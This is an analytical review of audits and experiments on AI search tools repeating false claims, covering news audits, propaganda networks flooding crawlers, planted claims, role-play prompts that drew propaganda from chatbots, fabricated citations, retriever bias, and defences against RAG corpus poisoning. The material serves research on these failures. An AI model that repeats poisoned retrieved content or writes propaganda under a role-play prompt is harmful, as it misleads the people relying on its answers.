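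The planted claims that succeeded were also easy tests, because they faced little or no competition from accurate sources. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that search interest in hot-dog-eating journalists was a flat line, so Germain had almost no competition for the topic. Nothing contradicted bixonimania until its inventors were exposed, because no doctor had reason to write that an unknown disease didn't exist. In the MIRAGE experiments, by contrast, correct documents stayed in the corpus, and adding more of them made the attack less effective.

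It is unclear whether Claude did not repeat the hot-dog claim because it judged Germain's page unreliable or because its search never returned the page.

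## Audits of what AI search tools cite and repeat

Auditors measure how often AI search tools pass on errors by asking public products a fixed set of questions and grading every answer. The result depends heavily on which questions they choose and what they count as an error.

### Ordinary news questions

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the largest of these audits with the BBC. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact. One of the questions, according to the German broadcaster DW, was "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?"

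They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) gives the rates for each assistant:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

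Gemini accounts for much of the headline result. For the other three assistants, an average of about 34% of answers had a significant issue of any kind, and 18% had a significant sourcing issue. Sourcing issues also include answers with no source at all, so the 31% figure does not measure how often assistants launder errors by citing sources.

The assistants had improved since December 2024, when 45 BBC journalists graded answers to 100 news questions and found significant issues in 51% of them, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. The EBU report compares this with 37% in the BBC's own share of the newer audit. No later edition of the audit seems to have appeared by July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the October 2025 figures.

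The BBC did not grade human summaries of the same news, so its audit can't show whether people would have done better. Citation errors allow a rough comparison with people. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study at Washington University in St. Louis in which the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews. That is lower than the 17% error rate Baethge and Jergas found for quotations in medical texts. But the two rates use different units, and most of the unsupported claims in the Google study had no citation, so they were not misquotations.

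An average can also hide serious mistakes. Aral and colleagues recount a case in which Google's AI answer said that women who had an abortion faced higher risks of infection and bleeding. The study it referred to had found those risks in women who decided against an abortion. The answer reversed the meaning of its source, as in Greenberg's examples of citation diversion.

In two earlier tests, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave AI search tools a narrower task: identifying where quotations from news articles came from. In the first, ChatGPT Search was confidently wrong in 146 of 200 attempts. In the second, CJR's *We compared eight AI search engines. They're all bad at citing news* (2025), the overall error rate was 60%, and Grok's was 94%, according to Aral and colleagues. The products have changed since, and asking a question about the news is a different task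 from asking where a quotation came from.

### False claims before and after a fact check

In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking chatbots about claims it was about to debunk. Reporters wrote a neutral question for each claim, put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT, and asked it again after publishing their article. In August, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months.

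The 39 are entries in a list, and one entry can cover several models. The list contains 60 wrong answers from before publication and seven from after. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate from these counts.

Of the 33 entries from before publication, 27 concern pictures or videos, so most of the errors were also not passed on from a written source. In one case, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro described an AI-generated image of a damaged Ryanair cabin window as real. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files, which would make pictures hard to identify.

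Full Fact asked a Gemini model whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities. The model correctly answered that there were no such reports, but wrongly added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs. The links it gave for this claim led to fake news articles of the kind Full Fact often debunks.

Publishing a fact check seems to have helped. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture answered correctly afterwards, and some corrected answers on other claims cited Full Fact's article. Two Gemini models still described a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Grok dropped a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but its new answer wrongly stated that he was not the mayor.

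This fits the MIRAGE experiments, in which adding correct documents weakened the attack. But Full Fact had no comparison group of claims that it asked about twice without publishing anything in between. Some answers might have changed anyway, because other outlets had covered the story or because chatbots' answers vary. Google also complained that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel for developers, and said that when it retested the same claims on its own website, the answers debunked them.

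Full Fact got very different results with less difficult questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put 22 questions to several chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the answers by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed topics such as voter ID. None of the chatbots repeated the main false claims behind the sensitive civic questions, but they sometimes gave outdated figures or presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

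### Neutral, leading and role-play prompts

The error rate depends on a question's wording as well as its subject. Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan of the Armenian news outlet CivilNet measured the effect of wording for *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (2026). They wrote three prompts for each of seven false or misleading narratives about Armenia. One asked neutrally, one assumed the claim was true, and one told the chatbot to play a role, such as a pro-Russian analyst, and write an article arguing for the claim.

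The journalists ran each prompt twice in Armenian, Russian and English on the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude, which gave 504 responses. Two language models scored the responses, and the journalists reviewed the scores. Direct propaganda appeared in 7.2% of responses to neutral prompts, 4.2% of responses to leading prompts and 53.3% of responses to role-play prompts.

With equal numbers of each prompt type, the overall rate is about 22%. Without the role-play prompts, an audit of the same chatbots and narratives would have reported about 6%. The 53.3% rate for role-play mostly measures whether a chatbot will write propaganda on request, which matters for misuse but is little evidence of what chatbots tell people who sincerely want to know the truth.

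The choice of narratives matters just as much. When asked neutrally whether internationally renowned artists had criticised Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, the chatbots wrongly answered yes in 11 of 24 responses (46%). On the other six narratives combined, they answered neutral questions wrongly in only one of 144 responses.

CivilNet chose the topic because of fake videos in which two rock stars, Dave Mustaine and Dani Filth, attacked Pashinyan. But the wrong answers it describes named other artists, and the journalists could find no such criticism from them. The chatbots may have drawn on a general story that the videos helped to spread, or they may have produced the names without a source. It is also hard to prove that no famous artist has criticised a politician, so it is safer to call those 11 answers unsupported than false.

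The leading questions produced fewer errors than the neutral ones, although one might expect them to do more harm, as when someone asked DuckDuckGo about Trump's death from rabies. CivilNet suggests that models recognise an openly false premise more easily. But the difference is only about five answers, and nearly all the neutral errors come from one narrative, so the difference could easily be chance.

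NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, wrote 30 questions about 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran. Some questions were neutral and others were leading, but none used role-play. In July 2026, they put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time.

NPR checked whether each answer began accurately, analysed the premise or the sourcing correctly at any point, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that met all three criteria was a debunk, one that met none was a complete failure, and anything in between was "muddled", which NPR also counted as a failure. Including muddled answers partly explains why NPR's failure rate, about a quarter, is so much higher than CivilNet's 6%, which covers only direct propaganda.

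Changes in how often chatbots refuse to answer can distort comparisons over time. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports NewsGuard's finding that chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers in August 2025. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), the rate had doubled in a year, during which developers had made chatbots refuse fewer questions and given them web access.

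A June 2024 audit by NewsGuard shows how much refusals could affect the measured rate of false claims. Of 570 responses, 152 stated a false claim outright, 29 repeated it with a disclaimer, 245 debunked it and 144 were refusals. False claims therefore appeared in 32% of all responses, but in 42% of those that weren't refusals. If the chatbots had answered the refused questions as reliably as the others, the measured rate would have risen by a third without their becoming any worse at telling true from false.

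### Comparison with ordinary search

Unlike most audits, NPR's graded search results as well as AI answers. It counted a search as a failure if every relevant result on the first page repeated the false claim uncritically, and an AI answer as a failure only if the answer did not challenge the claim at all. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often.

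The comparison uses fairly lenient criteria for both searches and AI answers. A search passes if any result on the page is sound, even if the reader clicks on another, and an AI answer passes if it challenges the claim anywhere. Google's and Bing's summaries are also hard to compare, because Google showed one for all but three questions and Bing for fewer than half. Google's summaries usually debunked the claims, while Bing's usually did not.

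AI answers and search engines linked to state-controlled or state-aligned sites at broadly similar rates. Aral and colleagues studied a much larger and more ordinary set of searches, using credibility ratings from a public database. They found that AI search linked to more low-credibility sources and fewer high-credibility ones than traditional search did. Their result concerns Google's AI answers rather than chatbots, so it is compatible with NPR's finding that summaries did worse than search and chatbots did better.

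One failure in NPR's test shows how a claim can borrow a publication's reputation. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI said the claim came from the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine never published it. Pro-Russian websites and state media had spread a video that imitated the magazine's branding. Meta AI didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

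### Propaganda networks and missing information

Some propaganda networks appear to publish more for machines than for people. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes NewsGuard's research on Pravda, a Moscow-based network that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024 and aims to influence chatbots by flooding search results and web crawlers. Hovhannisyan and colleagues also cite leaked documents about a plan by the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm, to create tens of thousands of cloned websites, partly for the same purpose.

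The number of articles is evidence of effort, but it doesn't show how many answers they change. The articles could reach a model through search or training, and the model might ignore them in either case. Counting citations only partly solves this problem. Two Euronews reports from 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* and *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds*, cover chatbots' use of sanctioned outlets (RSF is Reporters Without Borders), but a chatbot can cite such an outlet to debunk it.

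Another explanation is that chatbots repeat propaganda mainly when few other sources are available, which researchers call a data void. NPR describes a working paper in which Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. The similar rates of state-media links in AI answers and search results also suggest that chatbots are not especially prone to citing these sites.

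This helps to reconcile the high and low rates. Auditors who pick new, obscure falsehoods are testing data voids, where few journalists have yet examined the claims. Google similarly objected that NPR's questions were rare and unlike normal use. That is probably true, but people do ask about breaking news, and propagandists can choose to publish where there is little other coverage.

Both explanations can be right, since a network that publishes millions of articles helps create the imbalance Wack measured. If missing information is the larger cause, publishing accurate pages quickly should help, as it seemed to in Full Fact's trial. If the network's pages outrank accurate ones that already exist, the search tool has to rank or filter them differently. NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones, but that fits both explanations,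 because the topics Claude failed on may have had more propaganda and fewer reliable reports.

Reputable outlets can also publish errors that chatbots repeat. In June 2025, *The Telegraph* and News.com.au carried a claim that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. The airline Cargolux responded that its tracking data showed no flight had entered Iranian airspace. NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated the claim as fact. A filter for propaganda sites would not have caught the error in an answer that correctly cited *The Telegraph*.

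### Clinic marketing in health answers

Businesses also publish pages for search systems to find. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots* (2026) describes a study by Jeremy Snyder and colleagues of chatbot answers about stem cells, which many clinics sell as treatments despite weak evidence. In five cities in North America and Europe, the researchers asked six chatbots whether stem cells could help with autism, Alzheimer's disease or cerebral palsy. The 540 queries returned 5,025 links.

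Businesses selling treatments accounted for 23.4% of the links, compared with 49.1% for research institutions and 3.7% for government and other public bodies. The chatbots differed enormously:

| Chatbot | Links to for-profit medical providers |
|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

All six tools could presumably have found similar pages, so the spread in their results suggests that a company's choices about search and ranking matter a great deal. Grok did best here but made many of the mistakes on Full Fact's list, so a tool that avoids one kind of bad source may still be unreliable in other ways.

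About a sixth of the for-profit links, roughly 200, led to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that has nothing to do with stem cells. Snyder and colleagues believe these clinics wrote about stem cells only to appear in related searches. A page designed to rank well in a search engine will also suit a chatbot that uses one, so the clinics did not need to set out to fool a language model.

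The study counted sources but did not count errors. A clinic's page can accurately say that a treatment is unproven, and a chatbot can cite a clinic while warning against it. The researchers are concerned because such clinics often exaggerate benefits and use scientific language to seem legitimate. The researchers did not run the same questions through ordinary search, where clinics also work hard to rank highly, so it is unclear from the 23.4% figure whether chatbots made the problem worse.

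### AI-written pages as sources

AI search tools may cite pages that a language model wrote. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Most of the politics and health questions came from a public collection of what people had asked AI search tools in spring 2025, so they are closer to everyday use than a fact-checker's list. The tools cited 26,266 different pages.

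The researchers could extract the text of 19,154 of these pages, and ran it through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Pangram classed 3,056 pages, or 16%, as likely or highly likely to be AI-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's figure is probably too low, because it is a share of all the pages ChatGPT cited, including those the researchers couldn't read.

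The accuracy of the 16% figure depends on how often Pangram is wrong. In the researchers' tests, it correctly classified all 200 human-written texts and all 200 texts they had generated with recent models. But it missed 31% of 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. If it misses that many everywhere and never wrongly flags human writing, the true share is 16% divided by 0.69, or about 23%.

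Some of the 105 articles assumed to be AI-written may have had human authors, in which case Pangram missed fewer AI articles than it seemed to. The 200 human texts all date from before 2022, so they don't show how Pangram handles a paper that a scientist wrote and a model then polished. Pangram might flag such papers, which could explain why PubMed Central, the US government's archive of biomedical papers, was among the sites with the most flagged pages. The researchers checked 200 flagged pages for a statement about AI use and found none, so they could not independently confirm the classification.

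Allaham and Diakopoulos didn't check the pages' accuracy, and AI authorship doesn't make a page wrong. The greater concern is that if a model wrote a page by restating others, citing it amplifies their claims. Factually.co, which had 28 flagged pages, calls itself an "AI-powered research tool", so in those cases one AI system was citing another's answer.

Blocking a few sites would not exclude most of these AI-written pages. The 25 most cited sites accounted for 2.9% of them, and two-thirds of the sites with any such page had just one. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not examine ordinary search results, which may contain just as many.

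### Retracted papers

A retracted paper is a harder test than an outdated web page because its text still looks like sound research. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to assess the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise discredited articles, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or the relevant errors. When they asked the model whether claims from such articles were true, about two-thirds of its answers were positive.

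GPT-4o mini was a small model and is now old, and the test covered its own assessment, without search. A tool that looks up a paper online could find the retraction notice, but it could also miss it, because the notice is often on a separate page or in a banner at the top and may not be in the chunk of text that contains the finding.

Human reviewers do not set a very high standard for avoiding retracted work. In Xu and colleagues' study of retracted trials, more than a third of the reviews were published after a trial they included had been retracted. A search tool could check every paper against a list of retractions before citing it, which is much easier than judging whether an unfamiliar website is trustworthy.

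### Why the rates cannot be pooled

These audits can't simply be averaged into one error rate, because their methods would give different results even for a single answer. For example, an assistant might state in its first line that a dripping tap wastes 20,000 litres a year, citing a water agency page that doesn't give the figure, then say at the end that it could find no official measurement.

| Audit | Would this answer count against the assistant? |
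|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | Yes, for the wrong figure and the wrong source |
| NPR, main grading | Yes, as "muddled" |
| NPR, comparison with search | No, because the answer questions the claim at the end |
| Simon Fraser University | No, because the agency doesn't sell treatments |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Only if a language model wrote the agency's page |

Other auditors look for problems that none of these would record. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got the facts right but failed on context and judgement, and so made conspiracy theories seem more legitimate. Experts assessed six AI tools for Which?'s *Can you trust AI*, using 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights, where risky advice is a bigger worry than propaganda.

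Results for "Gemini" may also describe several different systems, because the audits accessed the products in different ways. Full Fact used developer APIs, CivilNet used free consumer versions, and Allaham and Diakopoulos used the public websites because earlier research had found that websites and APIs give different answers.

Companies also change answers after an auditor reports them. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing an AI summary for them, and Google said it had updated some of its responses. Anyone who repeats NPR's questions will probably find fewer errors, even if the tools are no better at handling other false claims.

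## What readers do with cited answers, and how errors return to the record

An error in an AI answer spreads only if someone accepts it and repeats it where a retriever can find it. Researchers have run controlled experiments on whether people accept such errors, but they know much less about whether people repeat them.

### Citations and trust ratings

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, including gun control, inflation and vaccines. Some participants saw an answer without references, and others saw one with references that were sometimes valid and sometimes broken or invented. Participants then rated how accurate, believable and trustworthy the answer was.

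People trusted an answer more and said they were more willing to share it when it had references, and invalid references had as much effect as valid ones. When each topic was analyzed separately, the effect was significant for only three of the nine: inflation, police oversight and whether AI will replace jobs. The experiment didn't test whether references make people believe a false answer, because the researchers varied the links and not the truth of the text.

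Highlighting a model's low-confidence passages lowered readers' trust, even when the display also marked high-confidence ones. A company that wants people to trust its answers therefore has a reason to add links and hide the model's uncertainty.

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate every answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. The citations were either relevant pages, which software found after ChatGPT had answered, or random pages from other people's questions. Answers with citations got higher ratings, but five citations did no better than one. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones.

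The gap between random and relevant citations is a little puzzling, because both appeared as bare numbers and looked identical unless participants moved the mouse over them to see the web address. They did this for 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). The gap may come from the few people who looked, or from chance. The analysis appears to treat each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

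### Accepting or rejecting a wrong answer

Trust ratings record what people say about an answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, also recorded what people did with it. They gave 308 participants hard factual questions and the responses of a fictitious assistant, which were right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. These are the shares of cases in which people submitted the assistant's answer as their own:

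| Assistant's answer | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, no explanation | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Wrong, with explanation | 82.8% | 76.9% |
| Right, no explanation | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Right, with explanation | 78.2% | 79.9% |

Links made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but they still accepted more than two-thirds of them. Yet when a wrong answer had no explanation, adding links raised people's rating of how well it was justified from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7. Researchers who had collected only ratings might have concluded that links made wrong answers more dangerous.

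People opened a link in 22 to 28% of cases. If the ten-point fall in the first row came entirely from the 28% of cases where they clicked, the links changed the outcome in about a third of them. In their comments, 45 participants wrote that they had overruled the assistant when a linked page contradicted it.

This good result depends on the linked pages. Kim and colleagues used real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, so a wrong answer often linked to a page that contradicted it. For example, an assistant might give 20,000 litres for a dripping tap and link to a page that gives 5,000. The experiment is good evidence that links help some people catch a citation that doesn't support its claim. If the tap answer had linked to the repair blog, opening the link would have seemed to confirm the wrong figure.

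The way people check cited answers may make this problem worse. *Who says that's true?*, a study from Technion in Israel, followed 30 people as they looked up everyday questions about science, health and food. Many checked whether the chatbot had accurately represented the sources it showed them, but did not compare several sources themselves. This check can catch a citation that leads nowhere, but it will miss an error that the chatbot accurately repeats from a cited page.

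### Who checks

*Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a survey in which 63 people had used chatbots for health information. Twelve of them (19%) had cross-checked the information, and 30 (48%) had followed the advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites. The figures are self-reported and the group is small.

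Aral and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center analysis of everyday browsing, in which Google users clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. The summaries may not have caused this difference, since the questions that bring them up may need fewer clicks anyway.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) measured checking more precisely, using a browser extension to log the pages people visited. The study gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was wrong on three of them, and let them use any other source. Some participants always checked and others never did. Whether someone checked depended mainly on attitudes they already held, such as how much they trusted chatbots, and less on the answer itself.

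An average checking rate hides differences between readers. If a quarter of readers open the links, some will catch many errors and others will miss every one, so a given reader does not have an independent one-in-four chance of catching each wrong answer.

People who consulted a second AI tool were more accurate, while those who used ordinary web search were not. But Yazan and colleagues had planted the errors in a single chatbot, so there was no reason to expect another tool to repeat them. If the error came from a page on the open web, a second tool might well retrieve the same page.

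### False health advice and a verification button

An experiment reported by Penn State University in September 2026 tested whether checking an AI's answers corrects people's false beliefs. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 adults that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, which then gave them false information, including the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Half the conditions used a chatty assistant and half a plainer one. Participants also had one of four verification options: none, a small warning icon, a button they had to press to continue, or an optional button.

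People trusted the chatty assistant more. According to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), the warning icon alone did not help, and trust fell only among people who pressed a button. Nearly half of those with a choice pressed it. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people checked only a tenth of answers, presumably because a footnote number is less inviting than a button labelled for checking.

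People who choose to check may have been more doubtful from the start. Comparing the group that had to press the button with the group that had no button avoids this problem, because participants were assigned to the groups at random. A more serious limitation is that every participant received false information, so the experiment can't show whether checking makes people better at telling true from false or just more suspicious of everything. The outcome was also a credibility rating, which measures only the trust people reported. Kim and colleagues included correct answers and recorded which answers people adopted, so their study provides better evidence that sources improve judgement.

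### From a reader to a new page

A cascade continues only if readers pass the claim on. Li and Aral found a higher willingness to share, but this was a stated intention, and most people who share an answer with a friend don't publish anything a retriever can index.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, came closer by asking people to write. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued for or against it. The models could raise belief as well as lower it. But when participants wrote mock social media posts, conversations against the theory greatly improved the posts, while those in favour had little effect.

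If this holds more widely, people pass on corrections more readily than errors. But it may not hold for duller claims. Someone who half believes a conspiracy theory has reason to worry about looking foolish in public, while few people would worry about that when repeating a statistic about dripping taps.

### References to papers that do not exist

Invented references are probably the best-measured traces of AI errors in the permanent record. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues built an automated system to check the references in 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers, and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. The system compared each reference with the database record for its identifier, then searched four databases for the references that did not match, according to *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) from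 CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota.

Of 97.1 million references, the team classed 4,046, in 2,810 papers, as fabricated because they found no such publication anywhere. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, rising to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by the opening weeks of 2026. The widely reported twelvefold increase is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025. The share of papers affected rose about tenfold from 2023 to early 2026.

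Most of the affected papers had only one or two invented references, but one 2025 paper on bladder surgery techniques had 18 out of 30. Each of the 18 fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) reports that some of them had already appeared in other papers and systematic reviews.

The sharpest rise came in mid-2024, which fits when language models became widely available, given the usual delay between writing a paper and publishing it. But the audit could not establish the cause, and part of the rise may have come from paper mills, which sell fraudulent papers.

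The count could be too high or too low. The system's precision was 91%, so around 360 of the 4,046 references may be real. But Practical Neurology notes that the team left out references without PubMed identifiers and did not estimate how many fabrications the system missed. Models often attach a real identifier to an invented paper. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o invented 35 of 176 citations and gave 33 of them a DOI, the permanent code that identifies a paper. Of those 33 codes, 21 led to real but unrelated articles.

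In early 2026, about one reference in 7,000 was invented, assuming papers had the usual number of references. Human authors seriously misrepresent their sources in roughly 8% of quotations, hundreds of times as often. The number of invented references is growing fast, but they are still a small share of the errors in scientific citation.

### Invented references and copied errors

*Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* uses the term "hallucinated citation" only for a reference to a work that does not exist. When a RAG system copies an error, someone could find and correct the source, such as the blog behind the figure of 20,000 litres, and perhaps change later answers. A hallucinated citation can't be corrected this way because the model composed it from patterns in its training.

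However, a nonexistent paper is easier to detect than a wrong figure, because even someone who doesn't understand the subject can search a database and find that the paper doesn't exist. Recognising that 20,000 litres is wrong requires some knowledge of taps.

A RAG system that can cite only the documents it has fetched should rarely invent a reference. The audit is therefore mainly evidence about people who let a model write from memory, and is weak evidence of how often retrieval goes wrong. But once a journal publishes a paper with an invented reference, a retriever can return the passage that contains the claim and its reference, and an assistant can cite the paper accurately. The user sees a link to a real, peer-reviewed article. If other authors copy the invented reference, anyone who searches for its title will find several papers that cite it, which makes it look more genuine.

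Review articles were 57% more likely than other papers to contain an invented reference. That is worrying because most of the citation paths in Greenberg's network passed through reviews.

Fraudulent papers already spread through citations without retrievers. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* describes 299 systematic reviews that cited articles from paper mills, 17 of them at least three times. The US government cited one of the 17 in a 2023 rule that added uterine cancer to the illnesses linked to the World Trade Center attack. The citation doesn't show that the rule depended on the fraudulent articles.

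### Retrievers that favour machine-written text

Retrievers may also rank text higher when a language model wrote it. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which retrievers that compare embeddings ranked machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. Researchers call this source bias.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) traces retrievers' bias toward machine-written text to their training. Developers train many retrievers on pairs of questions and passages labelled relevant or irrelevant. In these collections, the relevant passages tend to differ from the irrelevant ones in fluency and word choice, and machine-written text differs from human text in similar ways. A retriever can therefore learn to use style as a shortcut for relevance. The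 paper proposes this instead of an early explanation that retrievers reward text that is easy to predict, which machine-written text usually is.

The evidence for this explanation is fairly good. The bias was strongest and most consistent in retrievers trained with such labels, and giving other retrievers this training shifted their rankings towards machine-written text. Two changes aimed at the shortcut reduced the bias, so it is not inevitable. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) found no consistent preference in retrievers that match keywords.

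In the dripping-tap example, source bias could lead a retriever to rank an AI-written copy of the blog post above the original, even if the copy had dropped the blogger's hedge. The experiments used research retrievers, though, and commercial search engines also weigh other signals, such as a site's standing.

Preferring machine-written text isn't always a mistake. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) reports that language models favour such text when they choose between two descriptions. In the same study, people who didn't know who had written what chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones only 30% of the time, but chose its abstracts of scientific papers 65% of the time. Some of GPT-4's abstracts may have been clearer than the human ones.

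### How much of the loop researchers have measured

Studies have measured separate steps in how one wrong answer leads to another. Experiments have tested whether readers accept an answer, and laboratory tests have measured which sources the retriever favors. In the field, the *Lancet* audit counted invented references, and Allaham and Diakopoulos estimated that about 16% of the pages AI search tools cite are machine-written. Theoretical models, such as the one by Acemoglu and colleagues, describe the whole feedback loop. None of these experiments or audits follows a single false claim from an answer to a new page and on to another answer.

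A rough calculation shows which missing number matters most. Suppose a false page shapes A answers, a share b of readers accept the claim, and a share s of those readers publish a page that repeats it. Each page then leads on average to

R = A × b × s

new pages. If R is below 1, the claim dies out after about 1/(1 − R) pages in total, and if R is above 1, it spreads.

Suppose each page carrying a false claim reaches 10,000 readers through a model's answers (A), and one in 10,000 of those who accept the claim publishes it on a new page (s). Both numbers are invented. The share who accept it (b) comes from the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where 78% of people accepted an unexplained wrong answer without links and 68% accepted one with them. Each page then leads to an average of 0.78 new pages without links or 0.68 with them (R), and the claim ends up on about 4.5 or 3.1 pages in total.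 If one accepting reader in 5,000 publishes instead, R is 1.56 or 1.36, and the claim keeps spreading with or without links. Doubling the publishing rate changes R far more than adding links does, but none of these studies measured that rate.

In practice, growth would slow because the new pages would compete to answer the same questions. But a site that automatically publishes AI-written articles could keep the loop going even if no reader accepted the claim.

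### Corrections on the same route

Corrections can return through retrieval too, as they seem to have done for bixonimania and some of the claims Full Fact debunked. They can also reverse a model's effect on people's beliefs, as they did when Costello and colleagues corrected participants whom a model had persuaded of a conspiracy theory.

The *Lancet* audit is evidence that software can check references on a scale no group of people could manage. If about 360 of the flagged references were real, the system wrongly flagged roughly one genuine reference in 270,000. A journal that ran it on every manuscript would see about one false alarm per 7,000 papers. But the system can only establish that a cited paper exists, so it would miss a citation to a real paper that doesn't support the claim.

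Finding an error also doesn't remove it from the record. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to Eye on Optics. People often keep citing a paper even after it is retracted. *Metadata analysis of retracted fake papers in Naunyn-Schmiedeberg’s Archives of Pharmacology* found that other authors cited the fake papers an average of 4.3 times each before retraction and 4.1 times afterwards.

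## Tests of defences

A company can try to keep a false document out of the corpus, drop it after retrieval, limit its influence on the answer, or find and delete it once someone notices the error. In their survey of RAG security, Xu and colleagues counted 42 papers mainly about poisoning the corpus and only 4 mainly about protecting it. The other 52 papers on defences deal with later stages or with preventing leaks of private documents.

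### Controlling what enters the corpus

He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, tested a system that answers questions about UK building regulations. One defence was a manifest, a list of approved documents with a digital fingerprint of each. The system dropped retrieved passages from documents outside the list. On 72 questions with planted false text, the attack success rate fell from 15.7% to 2.3%, and the share of correct answers rose from 42% to 86%. The system refused none of these questions, and its accuracy on other questions did not fall.

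He also tested a defence that compared each answer with the passages it cited and withheld the answer if the passages did not confirm it. This cut the attack success rate to 4.6%, mostly because the system refused to answer 72% of the attacked questions. Its accuracy on questions without an attack fell from 90% to 15%. A low attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the refusal rate.

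Filtering by the manifest doesn't depend on what a document says, so it should block genuine documents that nobody has listed. A test of this used a genuine amendment from 2026 and 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 3 correctly without the amendment, 16 when the amendment was in the corpus and on the list, and 17 when it was in the corpus but unlisted. The filter therefore seemed not to reduce accuracy.

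The unlisted amendment still reached the model through the short descriptions that the software, LightRAG, writes of the things and relationships mentioned in its documents. The filter did not cover these descriptions. The amendment's wording appeared in them for 14 of the 16 questions He could check, and some planted claims got through in the same way. Extending the filter to the descriptions would make it safer, but would probably also block the amendment.

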